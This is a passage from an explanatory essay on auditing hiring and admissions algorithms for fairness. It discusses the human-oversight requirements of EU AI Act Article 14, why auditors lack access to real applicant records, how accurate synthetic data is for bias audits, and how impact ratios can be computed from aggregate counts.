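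The final text supports much of this. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. The overseers must be able to detect anomalies and to disregard or override an output, and an annual audit would come too late for that.

But Article 14 names no method and lets the measures depend on the risks and the context, so the "nothing else" condition is hard to meet. For the small admissions program, the university could give Unica a stored table of all 20 million scores, which would reveal every unfair comparator without a search. It could also choose a simpler system or stop using the program. A complete table is impossible for a system that reads CVs, which makes the case for a monitor stronger, but that case still depends on evidence that people make better decisions with a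 monitor such as FairnessMonitor. The Act probably requires some way for Unica to notice unfair scores in time, but its text doesn't establish that this has to be a search for synthetic counterparts.

### Why auditors lack real records

A new system has no records. Outsiders rarely see those of an established system, because employers have to protect applicants' privacy and vendors treat their software and its results as trade secrets. Biewer and colleagues note that intellectual property rights also prevent outsiders from examining commercial software. Even auditors hired by employers under Local Law 144 have had difficulty getting the data, according to interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite. An auditor who depends on the client for data also can't easily tell whether the client has left out an unfavourable year.

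Synthetic records can replace private ones, with some loss of accuracy. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) accepts average errors below 0.1, but an error half that size could change the result of a bias audit. If synthetic records kept the men's selection rate at 31% but misstated the 6-point gap between men and women by 5 points, the women's impact ratio would be either 0.65 or 0.97 instead of 0.81.

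Van Breugel and colleagues found that synthetic records can be better than real ones when only a handful of real cases exist. Synthetic records might therefore help with the 17 Native American women in the city's example, but the 1,181 women in the same example are enough for an auditor to rely on the real records.

An auditor may not need individual records to calculate impact ratios. The ratios depend only on the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, so an employer could keep the files and hand over the totals. The auditor would then have to trust the employer's counts, or visit and check a random sample of the files. Individual fairness is harder to audit this way because totals don't show whether two similar applicants got different scores.
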